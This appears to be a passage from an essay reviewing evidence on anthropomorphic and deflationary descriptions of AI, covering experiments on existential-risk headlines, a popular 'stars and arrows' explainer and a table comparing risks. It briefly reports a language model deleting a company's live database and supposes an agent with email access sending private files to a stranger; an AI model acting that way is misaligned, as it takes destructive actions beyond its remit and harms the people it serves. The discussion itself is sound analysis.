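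The claim that describing models as minds misplaces blame rests mainly on argument. People who say that a self-driving car showed poor judgement may overlook the company that built it. The review also cites Petersen and Almor's finding that presenting AI as an agent rather than an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, however, wording made no clear difference to how much responsibility people assigned to developers.

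### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics also worry that stories about powerful artificial minds distract from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for discussion of actual risks instead. Bender and Hanna made a similar appeal in *Scientific American* that year.

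In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

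The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
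| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests a distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the effect in that experiment probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40. In every group, participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

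This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make individuals care less about present harms. But the experiments did not measure how institutions divide their attention. A person can rate both dangers highly, while newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. To show that talk of extinction distracts these institutions, critics would also have to separate its effect from that of other events. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's release could have increased both investment in AI and fear of it.

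Campaigners may have a different reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, but their conclusion fits the Zurich participants' priorities.

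### A deliberately inaccurate explanation

Some people use deflationary descriptions as a remedy for anthropomorphism even though they know the descriptions are not quite true. Commoncog's *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI* describes its writer's father, who treated chatbots almost as gods and took their political opinions seriously. The article reports that calling ChatGPT "just autocomplete" does not work, because people compare it with the autocomplete on their phones and conclude that ChatGPT must be something more. If told that it only matches patterns, they answer that humans do too.

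As an alternative, the writer asks people to imagine words as stars with arrows between them. The arrow from "king" to "queen" resembles the one from "boy" to "girl". The training data includes a list of the ten best places to visit in London. When a user asks about Bali, the model moves the same arrows to the part of the sky around Bali and produces a similar list. The writer ends by saying that this is not thinking and that the model is not a person.

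The writer calls this "useful but not accurate". It is more confident than current research allows. A model's knowledge of a place is spread across its parameters instead of being stored at one point. It also draws on an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who warned that his version was not completely true of reinforcement learning.

Commoncog reports that the explanation changed how the father used chatbots and also worked on several friends. This is weak evidence, but it fits the experiments in which explicitly denying that a model has a mind had more effect than explaining how it works. The writer hopes the explanation protects people from AI-related psychosis, but admits having no evidence that it does.

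The explanation has a drawback when people apply it to agents. After a language model deleted a company's live database, a friend of the writer's described a coding agent's capabilities as "malicious" when discussing the case. The image of stars and arrows is a good reason to drop that word, but it doesn't show that a model could delete a database.

### Comparing the two errors

Both errors can make people careless, but in different situations. The table compares them by kind of risk.

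| Risk | Seeing a mind that is not there | Underestimating what a system can do |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Trusting an answer because the chatbot seems to know | Ignoring a correct and useful answer |
| Emotional dependence | Putting a chatbot's supposed needs first | Failing to expect that users will become attached |
| Misuse | Confiding in a "friend" that collects data for someone else | Leaving systems open to attacks by capable agents |
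| Loss of control | Trusting an agent because it seems well-meaning | Giving an agent access without supervision |

Some of the harms in the middle column, particularly emotional dependence, are better supported by evidence than the claim that deflationary language causes those in the right column. But emotional dependence mainly harms individual users, while an unsupervised agent can damage many organisations at once, and a loss of control might be impossible to reverse. Deflationary language could therefore do more harm even if it rarely leads to these outcomes.

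The psychologist Justin Barrett makes a similar comparison to explain why people see agents everywhere. Running from a bush that looks like a predator wastes a little effort, but failing to run from a real predator can be fatal. If being caught is 1,000 times as bad as running away, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 1,000.

That reasoning favours caution about agents, but it doesn't favour seeing minds in chatbots generally. Seeing a mind in something makes people more careful if they imagine a predator, but less careful if they imagine a friend. Users can stop seeing a chatbot as a friend without assuming it is harmless. A user can learn both that a chatbot does not care about her and that, with access to her email, it could send her private files to a stranger.
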